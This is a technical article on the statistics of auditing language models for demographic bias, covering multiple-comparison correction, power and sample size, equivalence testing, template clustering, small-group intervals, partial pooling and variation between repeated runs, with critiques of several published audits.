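If the group label makes no difference, every arrangement of a row's values is equally likely, so the shuffled tables show the gaps that chance alone would produce. Adding 1 counts the observed table as one of the possible arrangements and keeps the p-value above zero. The auditor averages the runs first because repeated answers to the same wording tend to agree, and shuffling them separately would make the chance gap look too small.

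Shuffling values only within their own rows can make the test much more sensitive. Suppose each religion gets the same 200 loan applications, and the model approves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10%. The overall approval rate is 50%, as before, but most of the variation is between strong and weak applications. Shuffling within rows leaves that variation out, so the threshold for ten religions is about 9.5 points. Shuffling the whole table would mix strong applications with weak ones and raise the threshold to about 15.8 points, so the auditor would usually miss a true gap of 12 points.

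Morla and colleagues warn against using this test with the average of the largest gaps on each prompt. Shuffling a row doesn't change its highest or lowest value, so the average stays the same and the p-value is always 1. They use the gap between group means instead, as in step 2.

One audit tested four models on decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage, giving each applicant or patient profile six kinds of name that signalled race and gender. In four of the 34 combinations of model, task and prompt style, all in hiring, score differences between the kinds of name remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. White men's names had the lowest mean score in all four, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100.

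A significant permutation test shows that the labels matter, but not which group is worst off. Morla and colleagues note that the test does not control the error rate for picking out the lowest of six groups afterwards. For some support, they split the profiles into an original half and a later half. White men's names came last in both, and they give the probability of this happening by chance as 0.028, or (1/6)². That figure would be right if they had predicted that white men would come last. If the first half suggested the group, only the second half tests it, and the probability of a match by chance is 1/6, or about 17%.

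### What counts as the family

The family of comparisons is the set over which the auditor controls the rate of false findings. No formula can determine it, but a useful rule is to include every comparison that could have become the main reported result. If the auditor decided in advance to study religion in one model, the 45 pairs of religious groups are enough. If the auditor tested three attributes and reported religion because it looked worst, the family includes the pairs from all three. If the auditor also tried nine models, or several outcomes and summary metrics, the family includes those comparisons too.

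Widening the family of comparisons raises the threshold only modestly. In the running example, the threshold for the religion gap is 15.8 points for religion alone, about 17.5 for three attributes, and about 20 for three attributes in nine models. If each attribute has the same number of comparisons, the last family has 27 times as many as the first, but its threshold is less than a third higher.

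Correcting for too few tests can make weak evidence look stronger. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) told models to answer exam questions as a person of a given sex, ethnicity or migrant status, and compared accuracy between pairs of personas. Five of its 720 tests found significant differences. Two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, but the correction covered only the pairs within one persona group, at most six, and ignored the repetition across four models and 18 subjects. Testing at the 5% level can be expected to produce up to 36 false findings in 720 tests, so even the original five are no evidence of bias. The paper also calls the differences negligible and mostly random.

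In the salary experiment, by contrast, models were asked what salary a user should request, and 111 of 400 comparisons between personas were significant. The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons in this experiment, but chance alone would produce only about 20 significant results. This is good evidence that personas affect the advice, though it doesn't show which of the 111 differences are real.

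The counselling audit by Adamczyk and colleagues used a much wider family of comparisons. They collected 243,000 responses from six models and pooled the models for the main analysis. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 111 of the 756 comparisons with an unlabelled student (14.7%) were significant. If they corrected all 756 together, the p-value limit was about 0.007, compared with 0.00007 under Bonferroni, and about five or six of the 111 findings could be false. The strong effects of income would then also have loosened the limit for race. They also tested each model on its own, with separate corrections, and for GPT-5.2 only one of the 14 groups, working-class students, differed significantly from the baseline.

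The audit found that vague, negative case notes raised the ratings of nearly every group. A chance error in the shared baseline could produce the same result, but that explanation is unlikely because the pattern recurred across counselling contexts, each with its own baseline responses.

The audit's most striking gap is 0.98 points on a four-point scale. When the prompt gave only the student's background, the models rated low-income students 0.59 points below the baseline for graduation planning and affluent students 0.39 points above it. The reported tests compare each group with the baseline, not the two groups with each other. To test the gap as a maximum, the auditor would need one of the methods for the range.

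An auditor can also change the family after seeing the data. Morla and colleagues had planned to correct over every combination they tested, but some appeared twice, once with 12 profiles and again with 24 that included the first 12. They removed the duplicates and disclosed the change. Four findings remain significant with the revised family and six with the original one. Three remain significant under Benjamini–Yekutieli, a stricter form of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for any kind of dependence between tests. Publishing all three counts lets readers see how much the number of significant findings depends on the choice of family and correction.

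Some studies correct for multiple testing at only one level. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the many words tested within each comparison, but not across its nine subject domains, its models or its metrics. It therefore treats patterns across domains as descriptive. For future work, it recommends hierarchical control of the false discovery rate, which corrects at more than one level.

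### Pairs chosen in advance

An auditor who chooses a pair of groups before collecting data can test the gap between them without correcting for the other pairs. Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of gap in *RupeeBias*. They asked nine models for advice on salaries, raises, job offers and freelance prices in India. Each prompt named one of 87 identities across six attributes and was written in either English or a mix of Hindi and English.

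For each attribute, they chose one pair that Indian law or social research had already singled out, such as Brahmin and Dalit for caste or Hindu and Muslim for religion. They call the signed difference between the pair's means the Canonical Pair Gap. Their Maximum Observed Gap is the largest difference between any two identities within the attribute, relative to the average of the two. Finding it requires comparing 10 pairs for gender, 276 for caste and 435 for regional identity.

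Nair and colleagues give a 95% interval for each maximum but do not describe any correction for having searched for the maximum. If they resampled only the pair with the largest gap, the interval treats that pair as if they had chosen it in advance. If they searched for the maximum again in each resample, the interval is unreliable because the ordinary bootstrap fails for maxima. Either way, an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence of a real gap.

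Nair and colleagues computed the intervals around their average gaps by resampling matched pairs of responses, which treats the pairs as independent. But many pairs share a response. Each response about regional identity belongs to 29 pairs, and a full set of 39,150 responses from one model makes 383,400 pairs. Treating them as independent greatly overstates the amount of information, which helps explain why the average gap for Gemini 3 Flash, 8.1%, has an interval of only 8.1% to 8.2%. Resampling whole sets of matched prompts would avoid this problem.

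The canonical pairs avoid the scan within each attribute, but they still involve many tests. Six pairs, four kinds of advice and nine models give at least 216 combinations, and Nair and colleagues mark each one whose 95% interval excludes zero. If the models had no bias, about 11 would be marked by chance. A single mark is therefore weak evidence, but a pattern across models can be convincing. For example, several models suggested more money for a person with no disability than for one with an intellectual disability, in more than one kind of advice.

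They did correct another set of tests, which checked whether the same identities kept ranking high or low across prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 had moderate gaps but the most consistent ranking, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B had large gaps and little consistency. A large gap with an unstable ranking could be mostly noise, so the maximum gap is more informative when reported with the ranking's consistency.

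### Auditing many subgroups at once

Some audits need an interval for every group, including intersectional groups that overlap. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a bootstrap method for this. The auditor first estimates each group's disparity, which is its average result minus a target such as the overall average, and then resamples the data many times. In each resample, the auditor subtracts every group's original estimate from its new one, divides the difference by the error expected for a group of that size, and records the largest result. The auditor then multiplies the 95th percentile of these recorded values by each group's expected error to get that group's margin. Subtracting the margins from the original estimates gives lower bounds that cover all the groups at once.

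The ordinary bootstrap fails for a maximum because chance has already spread the groups' estimates apart. Subtracting each group's original estimate removes that spread, but the method relies on large samples. In one simulation with 100 to 1,600 observations, intervals meant to cover every group 90% of the time did so in 81% to 89% of trials.

They use Benjamini–Hochberg for a different task, flagging groups whose disparity exceeds a set tolerance. They tried it on records of 6,781 people from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, where a false positive is someone rated high-risk who did not reoffend. With the false discovery rate held at 10%, the method flagged nearly every group of people under 25. Earlier work had found a higher false positive rate for Black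 defendants than for white ones, and they traced much of this difference to younger Black defendants.

Overlapping groups usually complicate Benjamini–Hochberg, because the same people count in several tests. Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure still keeps the share of false flags within the set limit in large samples if the outcome is yes/no and the auditor knows the target in advance. They expect this to hold more widely, and in their simulations with an estimated target the share was well below the limit.

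### Whether correction hides real harm

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real bias harder to detect. In the running example, a gap of 12 points would be significant for gender but not for religion, only because the audit includes more religions. Adding small religions so that they aren't overlooked makes it harder to show bias against any of them. A developer could even add groups to make a significant result less likely.

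A gap below the threshold could be due to chance, but that doesn't show that the model is fair. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, contrast two burdens of proof. An "optimist" presumes that a model is fair until the data show that it performs below a set standard for some group, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair until the data show that it meets the standard for every group. Suppose the standard is 70% accuracy, and the model is right for 12 of 20 people in a small group. The formula they use gives a range of about 42% to 78% for its true accuracy in that group. Because the range includes values above and below 70%, the model passes the optimist's test and fails the pessimist's.

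The pessimist's test needs no correction for the number of groups, because a model that truly fails one group can pass the audit only if that group's own test wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time. This standard is demanding when applied to gaps. With 200 responses for each of ten religions, an audit of the fair model could typically rule out only true gaps larger than about 19 points.

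An auditor who wants to find harm without announcing false discoveries can separate screening from confirmation. Screening lists gaps that deserve a closer look, so missing a gap is worse than raising a false alarm. The reverse holds for confirmation, which supports a public claim. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) develops separate tests for the two purposes and stresses that a screening alert does not certify a violation. Both tests check whether a gap exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. For a group whose gap is exactly at the tolerance, the confirmation test raises a false alarm 5% of the time, while the more sensitive of the screening tests does so 12.6% of the time in the paper's main illustration.

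The screening test is more complicated than it needs to be. Part of it compares two random halves of the same group, which provides no information about bias but triggers alerts 5% of the time even for groups well within the tolerance. A plain one-sided test with its false-alarm rate raised to 12.6% does better, according to the paper's own large-sample formulas. For a gap two standard errors beyond the tolerance, it would raise an alert about 80% of the time, compared with 74% for the screening test.

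Cherian and Candès disagree with Tang and colleagues about how serious a false flag is. They accept a weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false certificate of fairness worse than a false accusation. That is reasonable if a flag leads to further testing, but the stricter guarantee of Tang and colleagues' confirmation test is more suitable if a flag leads to a fine or a lawsuit.

Researchers with a fixed set of records can split it between the two stages, as Cherian and Candès suggest when the number of possible groups is unlimited. An auditor of a language model can instead collect new responses for the second stage, and can retest more than one pair. Suppose the auditor shortlists the five widest religious gaps and collects 1,000 new responses for each group involved. The auditor then corrects for only five comparisons, and the Bonferroni threshold is about 5.8 points instead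 of 16.3, so the confirmation stage can detect much smaller gaps than the original audit could. A shortlisted gap that fails the new test may still be real, so the auditor should also publish the new estimate and interval for that gap.

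## Small groups and the smallest gap an audit can detect

A significance test can miss a real gap if the audit collects too few responses. Suppose the loan model instead approves 52.5% of Christian applicants and 47.5% of Hindu applicants. With 200 responses per group, the observed gap has a standard error of 5 points and must exceed 9.8 points to be significant. It would be significant in only about 17% of audits if the auditor had planned this one comparison in advance, and in about 1% with a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs of religions.

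The probability that a test detects a true gap of a given size is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest detectable gap is the true gap at which the test reaches that power. It is larger than the significance threshold, because a true gap exactly at the threshold would produce an observed gap below it half the time. For approval rates near 50% and n responses per group,

smallest detectable gap = (z₁ + z₂) × √(0.5/n)

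The square root is the standard error of the gap. The first multiplier, z₁, sets the significance threshold. It is 1.96 for one planned comparison and 3.26 for 45 pairs with a Bonferroni correction. The second, z₂, is 0.84, because 80% of observed gaps pass the threshold when the true gap is 0.84 standard errors above it. Solving for n gives about 1,570 responses per group to detect a 5-point gap with one planned comparison, and about 3,400 with 45 pairs.

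| Responses per group | Smallest detectable gap, one planned comparison | Smallest detectable gap, 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points | 41 points |
| 200 | 14 points | 21 points |
| 800 | 7 points | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 7 points |
| 3,400 | 3.4 points | 5 points |

Low power also inflates the gaps that an audit does find. If the true gap is 5 points and only gaps above 9.8 points are significant, every significant estimate is at least 1.96 times the true size.

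Using the same prompts for each group can greatly reduce the sample size needed, because differences in strength between applications cancel out of the gap. If the model approves half of the applications 90% of the time and the other half 10%, about 565 shared applications are enough to detect a 5-point gap, provided the gap is similar for every application. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general formula for two models that answer the same questions, and it also applies to two groups that share prompts. Miller recommends calculating the power before running an evaluation. Free software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library, can do this, and its simulation option allows for shared prompts.

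### When an audit finds no significant gap

Suppose an audit with 200 responses per group finds a gap of 2 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −7.8 to +11.8 points, so the auditor can't rule out a true gap of 10 points. "No significant bias" would describe the test accurately, but many readers would take it to mean that the model treats the groups alike.

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* also infers too much from a nonsignificant result. It compared 35 pairs of explanations that varied a combination of attributes with pairs that varied only one, and found no significant difference. The paper warns that the sample is too small to detect modest effects, but it also calls the result "informative" and says it indicates that the disparities are comparable in size. Even if every pair were independent, comparing 35 pairs with all 365 single-attribute pairs would have at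 least 80% power only for differences of about half a standard deviation or more.

To claim that a gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the gap is large. The auditor first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable gap, such as 5 points. The auditor then tests the hypothesis that the true gap is +5 points or more and, separately, the hypothesis that it is −5 points or less. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the auditor can claim that the gap is smaller than 5 points in either direction. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

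Suppose the observed gap is 2 points. With 200 responses per group, the 90% interval runs from −6.2 to 10.2 points, so the model fails. With 10,000 responses per group, the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2 points, so the model passes. It passes even though the gap is significantly different from zero, because a real gap can still be smaller than the margin.

Showing that a gap is small takes at least as much data as finding one. If the true gap is zero, the auditor needs about 1,710 responses per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin. If the true gap is 2 points, the number doubles to about 3,400. The auditor can claim that the maximum disparity is small only if every pair of groups passes. The 45 pairs of religions need no correction for multiple comparisons, for the same reason as in the pessimist's test. But even if the model is perfectly fair, the auditor needs about 3,700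 responses per religion.

The auditor must choose the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could always pick one just wide enough to pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts a method that fixes its margins in advance.

### What counts as an independent response

All these sample sizes assume independent responses, but responses to the same template tend to resemble each other. Suppose an audit collects a thousand responses, 125 from each of eight loan templates. If one template happens to describe a situation in which the model is unusually hard on Hindu applicants, all 125 responses to it will share that bias.

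For k templates with m responses each, the number of independent responses that would give the same precision is

effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total variation that lies between templates. Each response counts as an independent observation if ρ is zero, but all the responses to a template count as a single observation if ρ is one. The table shows the effective sample size of an audit with 1,000 responses.

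| Templates | Responses per template | Effective size if ρ = 0.05 | Effective size if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 690 | 357 |
| 8 | 125 | 139 | 39 |

Collecting more responses to the same eight templates would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k/ρ, which is 160 when ρ is 0.05 and 40 when ρ is 0.2.

When all groups share the templates, the auditor should calculate ρ from the differences between groups, which captures only how much the gap varies from template to template. Miller's formula for the standard error in this case uses the difference between the two groups for each matched pair of responses. The auditor subtracts the average difference from each of these, adds up the results within each template, squares each template's total, and sums the squares. The auditor then takes the square root of that sum and divides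 it by the number of pairs to get the standard error.

Each group has its own names, so the effects of individual names don't cancel out of the gap between groups as the effects of shared templates do. Suppose the choice of name typically shifts the approval rate by 3 points, and the auditor uses five names per group. Each group mean then has an error of about 3/√5 = 1.3 points that more responses can't remove. The gap between two groups has an error of 1.9 points, so the smallest detectable gap can't fall below about 5 points unless the auditor adds more names.

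The correction can be large. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models on a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the clustering formula on real results. A small model answered sets of 100 school mathematics problems. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score between sets was 2.7 points. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

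In that experiment ρ was about 0.74, so the formula predicts that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but it grew by a factor of 3.5. Qiu traced the difference to the comparison set, which used much of a limited pool of templates and so varied less than the formula assumes. For software tasks from a few code repositories, ρ was typically only 0.034, and 40 tasks from two repositories were equivalent to about 26 chosen at random. Both experiments measured accuracy, so these values of ρ may not apply to gaps between groups.

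Auditors also can't estimate uncertainty well from very few templates. The usual method is to resample whole templates, but with ten templates the resulting intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time. Qiu instead estimated ρ from other questions and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. An auditor with eight templates could similarly use an estimate of ρ from an earlier, larger audit.

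### Forty pairs from eight templates

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* reports its highest mean effect size, 0.82, for religion. That figure comes from 40 pairs of explanations, but only eight templates, each given to five models. The lowest, 0.65 for gender, comes from 21 templates. The paper advises caution about the religion result because of the small sample.

The signed results are easier to interpret. Explanations for Muslim applicants gave 1.55 fewer distinct reasons on average than those for Christian applicants (p = 0.032). The test treated all 40 pairs as independent. If the five models tended to react to a template in the same way, the number of independent observations would be closer to eight. With eight observations, the same kind of test is significant only if all eight differ in the same direction, because seven out of eight gives a p-value of 0.07.

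The effect sizes have another problem, which more templates would not solve. The study took the absolute difference within each pair, then divided the average of these differences by their standard deviation. If the signed differences were just normally distributed noise centred on zero, this ratio would be 1.32, higher than the average for any of the five attributes. A high value is therefore not evidence of bias. The significance tests checked only whether the absolute differences were typically above zero, as they would be for almost any two texts that aren't identical. Comparing explanations for two names from the same group would have shown how much difference to expect without any demographic change.

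### Intervals for very small groups

The usual 95% interval is the group mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and found that these intervals are too narrow. With 100 questions, they contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Ordinary bootstrap intervals were also too narrow.

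The failure is most obvious when a model approves everyone. If all 20 applicants in a group succeed, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, which for an observed rate p and z = 1.96 is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 approvals out of 20, the 95% interval runs from 84% to 100%. Another recommended option is a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely and then updates on the data. It gives almost the same answer here and extends easily to a gap between two groups. The auditor draws thousands of plausible rates for each group, subtracts one group's rates from the other's, and takes the middle 95% of the differences.

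In their simulations of small, clustered evaluations, even intervals based on clustered standard errors were too narrow. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave reliable intervals at every sample size, and it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same kind of model it assumed.

### Including or leaving out small groups

Splitting people by several attributes at once soon produces groups too small to measure. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. A quarter of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race have fewer than ten patients.

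Auditors often leave small groups out or merge them into "other". Either choice can hide the people the model treats worst, and merging can also make opposite gaps cancel out. But if auditors keep the groups separate, their estimates may be mostly noise. Himmelreich and colleagues call this the intersectionality problem. They calculate that a European audit covering three yes/no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities would have 2,592 combinations.

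An auditor who writes the applications can collect as many responses as needed for every combination, unlike one who relies on records of real people. At 1,570 responses per combination, the European audit would need about 4.1 million responses. Even then, the auditor might have only a handful of names that readers associate with a small group, and collecting more responses can't make up for having so few names.

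Under New York City's Local Law 144, an auditor may exclude from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data (*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, Rules of the City of New York). The published summary must still justify the exclusion and give the category's number of applicants and selection rate. The city added the exclusion after public comments, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). In *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) describe it as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines.

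In the rule's invented example, 17 of the 2,571 applicants are Native American or Alaska Native women, and the tool selects 7 of them. Their impact ratio of 0.789 is the lowest in the table and the only one below the four-fifths line. Leaving them out raises the lowest ratio to 0.806, for Black men.

However, if the tool had selected one more of the 17 women, their ratio would have been 0.90. The Wilson interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%. Their gap from white men, the most selected category, is 11 points, or about 0.9 standard errors. The gap for Black men is 10 points, but it is about 2.5 standard errors because there are 226 of them. The women therefore fall below the four-fifths line on weak evidence of a disparity, while Black men pass despite much stronger evidence of one.

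A percentage is also a poor test of whether a category is too small, and a minimum number of people would make more sense. In an audit of 100,000 people, the auditor could exclude a category of 1,900, even though that is plenty for a reliable estimate. In another of the rule's examples, which has 168 applicants, the auditor must include a category of four people because it makes up 2.4% of the total.

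The rules also allow employers to use test data if their historical data are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit. The rules' definitions don't explain this phrase, and its meaning is unclear because statistical significance is a property of a comparison rather than an audit. Requiring enough data to detect a gap of a stated size would give auditors a standard they could apply.

Weighting each group's gap by its share of the population keeps small groups in the audit, but Himmelreich and colleagues object that it lowers the standard for minorities. If the limit on the weighted gap is 1 percentage point, the weighted gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, however badly the model treats that group.

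They add that weighting each group's gap by its share of the data discourages data collection. Suppose a model is right 15% of the time for one group and 85% of the time overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.7 points. If the auditor collects more data until the group makes up 20%, and overall accuracy stays the same, the weighted gap rises to 14 points. The model would go from passing to failing only because the auditor collected more data. Their "optimist's" test has a related weakness, because a model is more likely to pass it when data are scarce.

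### A maximum that needs fewer samples

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worst-case measure that an auditor can estimate even with billions of subgroups. The measure, maximum subgroup discrepancy, compares two populations, such as approved and rejected applicants. It is the largest absolute difference, across all subgroups, between a subgroup's share of one population and its share of the other.

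With d yes/no attributes, there are up to 3^d subgroups, because a definition can require each attribute, exclude it or ignore it. But the error that the auditor must allow for depends on the logarithm of the number of subgroups, which grows only in proportion to d. With N people from each population, the true discrepancy exceeds the observed one by no more than

4√((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. For ten attributes, 95% confidence and a limit of 5 points, N is about 78,000. For twenty attributes, the number of subgroups rises from about 59,000 to 3.5 billion, but N rises only to about 142,000.

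The measure achieves this by estimating something easier than how well the model treats each group. If a model approves half of all applicants, a subgroup's discrepancy equals four times its share of applicants multiplied by the gap between its approval rate and the overall rate. If the model rejects every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants, the gap is 50 points, but the discrepancy is only 4 × 0.01 × 50 = 2 points. The measure therefore has the fault that Himmelreich and colleagues find in weighting by population share. It suits an auditor looking for differences that affect many people, but a low score is little evidence of how the model treats small groups. Němeček and colleagues also excluded subgroups with fewer than ten people from their experiments.

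### Partial pooling

Partial pooling keeps small groups in the audit but moves each group's estimate towards the overall mean, with the noisiest estimates moving furthest:

pooled estimate = w × group mean + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group mean, and τ is the standard deviation of the true group means. The auditor can estimate τ² with the corrected variance between groups. For a fair model, this estimate is close to zero, so the pooled estimates are all near the overall mean and the maximum disparity is correctly close to zero.

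Suppose the overall approval rate is 50%, τ is 5 points, and the auditor observes an approval rate of 30% for one religion. The pooled estimate depends on the number of responses behind that figure:

| Responses | Standard error | Weight on the group's own mean | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.2 points | 0.17 | 46.7% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.67 | 36.7% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 0.95 | 31.0% |

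*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) includes a short proof that pooling reduces the error on average. The expected squared error of the pooled estimate is w times that of the raw group mean. For groups with 20 responses, the typical error falls from 11.2 points to 4.6.

That is an average over many groups, most of which are close to the overall mean. If the model approves only 30% of applicants from a religion with 20 responses, that group's pooled estimate will average 46.7%, and a true gap of 20 points will shrink to 3.3 on average. The method works worst for a small group that the model treats very differently from the rest, which is the kind auditors most need to find. Pooled estimates also vary less than the true group means, so the gap between the highest and lowest estimates will tend to understate the maximum disparity.

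Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression that draws on results from related groups instead of moving every group towards one overall mean. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can then use the results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. In their tests, the regression was considerably more accurate than separate group means, especially for small groups. It can also include effects specific to a combination of attributes, but it shrinks them when the data are sparse, so a harm that affects only one small combination can still largely disappear from the estimate.

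An auditor who uses pooling should publish the raw group means, their intervals and the response counts alongside the pooled estimates. If a small group has an extreme raw mean, the auditor can collect more responses for it, using new templates and names where possible, before deciding whether the gap is noise.

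## Variation between repeated runs and between trainings

An auditor can collect more responses by writing new applications or by sending the old ones to the model again. Resending is easier, but the answers often differ from the first ones. Chance affects an audit at several points, and each is relevant to a different question.

| Source of variation | How to observe it | What it makes uncertain |
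|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Send the same prompt again | This response |
| Server arithmetic | Send the same prompt again with random choice switched off | This response |
| Silent updates | Send the same prompts on a later date | Which model the audit describes |
| Generated prompts and judge models | Generate the prompts again, or score the same responses again | The estimate for this model |
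| Random seed in training | Train the model again | What the training method tends to produce |

A bank choosing a loan model wants to know how that model treats applicants on average, so it needs enough responses to average out the first two sources of variation. It can ignore variation between trainings because it will use the exact model it tested. A researcher who claims that a training method reduces bias must account for that variation, because a single trained model may show less bias by chance.

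### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, then usually draws one at random. A setting called the temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the model uses the probabilities as they are, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable word. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% when asked whether to approve an application, it will refuse about one such application in ten at temperature 1 and none at temperature 0.

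Commercial services can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. This happens because computers round the results of calculations. A computer that kept only three significant figures would calculate (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Real computers keep more figures, but the order of additions still affects the last ones. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions depends on the size of the batch, according to *LLM-42* (2026). Other people's traffic can therefore slightly change the probabilities for an auditor's prompt. If the top two words are nearly tied, this can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and one different word can change the rest of the response.

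Fixing the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, doesn't solve this, because a seed controls only the choice of words (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026). Removing the other variation requires server software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on the batch. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that some serving systems have begun to adopt such software.

Temperature 0 can also distort the gap. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 51% for every Christian applicant and 49% for every Hindu one, the gap is 2 points at temperature 1 and 100 points at temperature 0. If the probabilities are 80% and 60%, the gap falls from 20 points at temperature 1 to zero at temperature 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. An auditor should use the temperature at which the model will make real decisions.

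A provider can also change a model without changing its name, for example by training it further, compressing it, or editing the hidden instructions that come before each conversation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 model services from 10 providers over more than four months. The checks found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. All but three involved models with published weights, which users might expect to stay the same. Two providers declined to give the researchers details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly.

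If an auditor tests Christian applicants on Monday and Hindu applicants on Tuesday, a model update overnight could look like religious bias. Sending the prompts in random order prevents this. The auditor can also send the same few prompts at the start and end of the audit to check for an update, and should publish the dates of the audit.

### What more runs can and cannot remove

Suppose an audit sends P prompts for each group and repeats them in R runs. If the prompts are a random sample of the cases that matter,

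variance of a group mean = σ²_prompt / P + σ²_run / (P × R)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. In the first term, the prompt part, σ²_prompt is the variance of the true approval rates across prompts. In the second, the run part, σ²_run is the variance of repeated answers to one prompt, averaged over the prompts. R appears only in the second term, so increasing the number of runs doesn't reduce the first.

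For the model that approves half of the applications 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, each application's true approval rate differs from the overall mean of 0.5 by 0.4, so σ²_prompt is 0.4², or 0.16. The answers to any one application have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1, so σ²_run is 0.09. With 200 applications and one run, the variance of the mean approval rate is (0.16 + 0.09)/200 and the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, the same as in the running example.

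| Applications | Runs | Responses per group | Standard error of a group mean | Standard error of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.9 points | 1.2 points |
| 200 | 100 | 20,000 | 2.8 points | 0.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.0 points |

Running the same 200 applications 100 times leaves the standard error of a group mean at 2.8 points. Running 2,000 applications once reduces it to 1.1 points with a tenth as many responses.

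The last column is for a gap between two groups that share the same applications. The strength of a shared application cancels, so the prompt part comes only from how much the gap varies from one application to another, which the table assumes has a standard deviation of 10 points. The run part doubles because chance affects the answers for both groups. Reruns therefore help much more here, and ten runs cut the standard error from 3.1 points to 1.2. Even unlimited reruns would leave it at 0.7, because the 200 applications may include too many on which the model happens to favour one group.

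Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared pairs of models on the same questions and similarly found that randomness in the responses usually added more noise than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant if the analysis used one answer per question and ignored that both models had answered the same questions. Comparing the models question by question and averaging many answers to each reduced this threshold to between 2 and 4 points. These results are for accuracy, so the relative size of the two sources of noise may differ for gaps between demographic groups.

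Wang also warns that a common error bar, the standard deviation of the score over several runs, covers only the variation between runs. In the loan example, a group's approval rate would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, but its standard error as an estimate for new applications is 3.5 points. The smaller figure is appropriate only if nobody will use the model on other applications.

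### Why two runs can name different worst groups

Suppose the model treats all ten religions alike, and the auditor sends the same 200 applications for each. Only the run part separates the group means, so each has a chance error of 2.1 points relative to the others. The expected maximum disparity is 3.08 × 2.1, or about 6.5 points. (It was 10.9 points when each religion had its own applications.)

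A second run, like any full retest, would probably find a similar gap between different religions. The two runs have a one in ten chance of having the same lowest group, and a one in 90 chance of having the same lowest and highest groups. If the first run puts Hindu applicants last and the second puts Sikh applicants last, the auditor has two contradictory findings, each with a gap of about 6.5 points.

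The auditor can either calculate the maximum disparity for each run and average the results, or average each group's results over all the runs and then calculate one maximum disparity.

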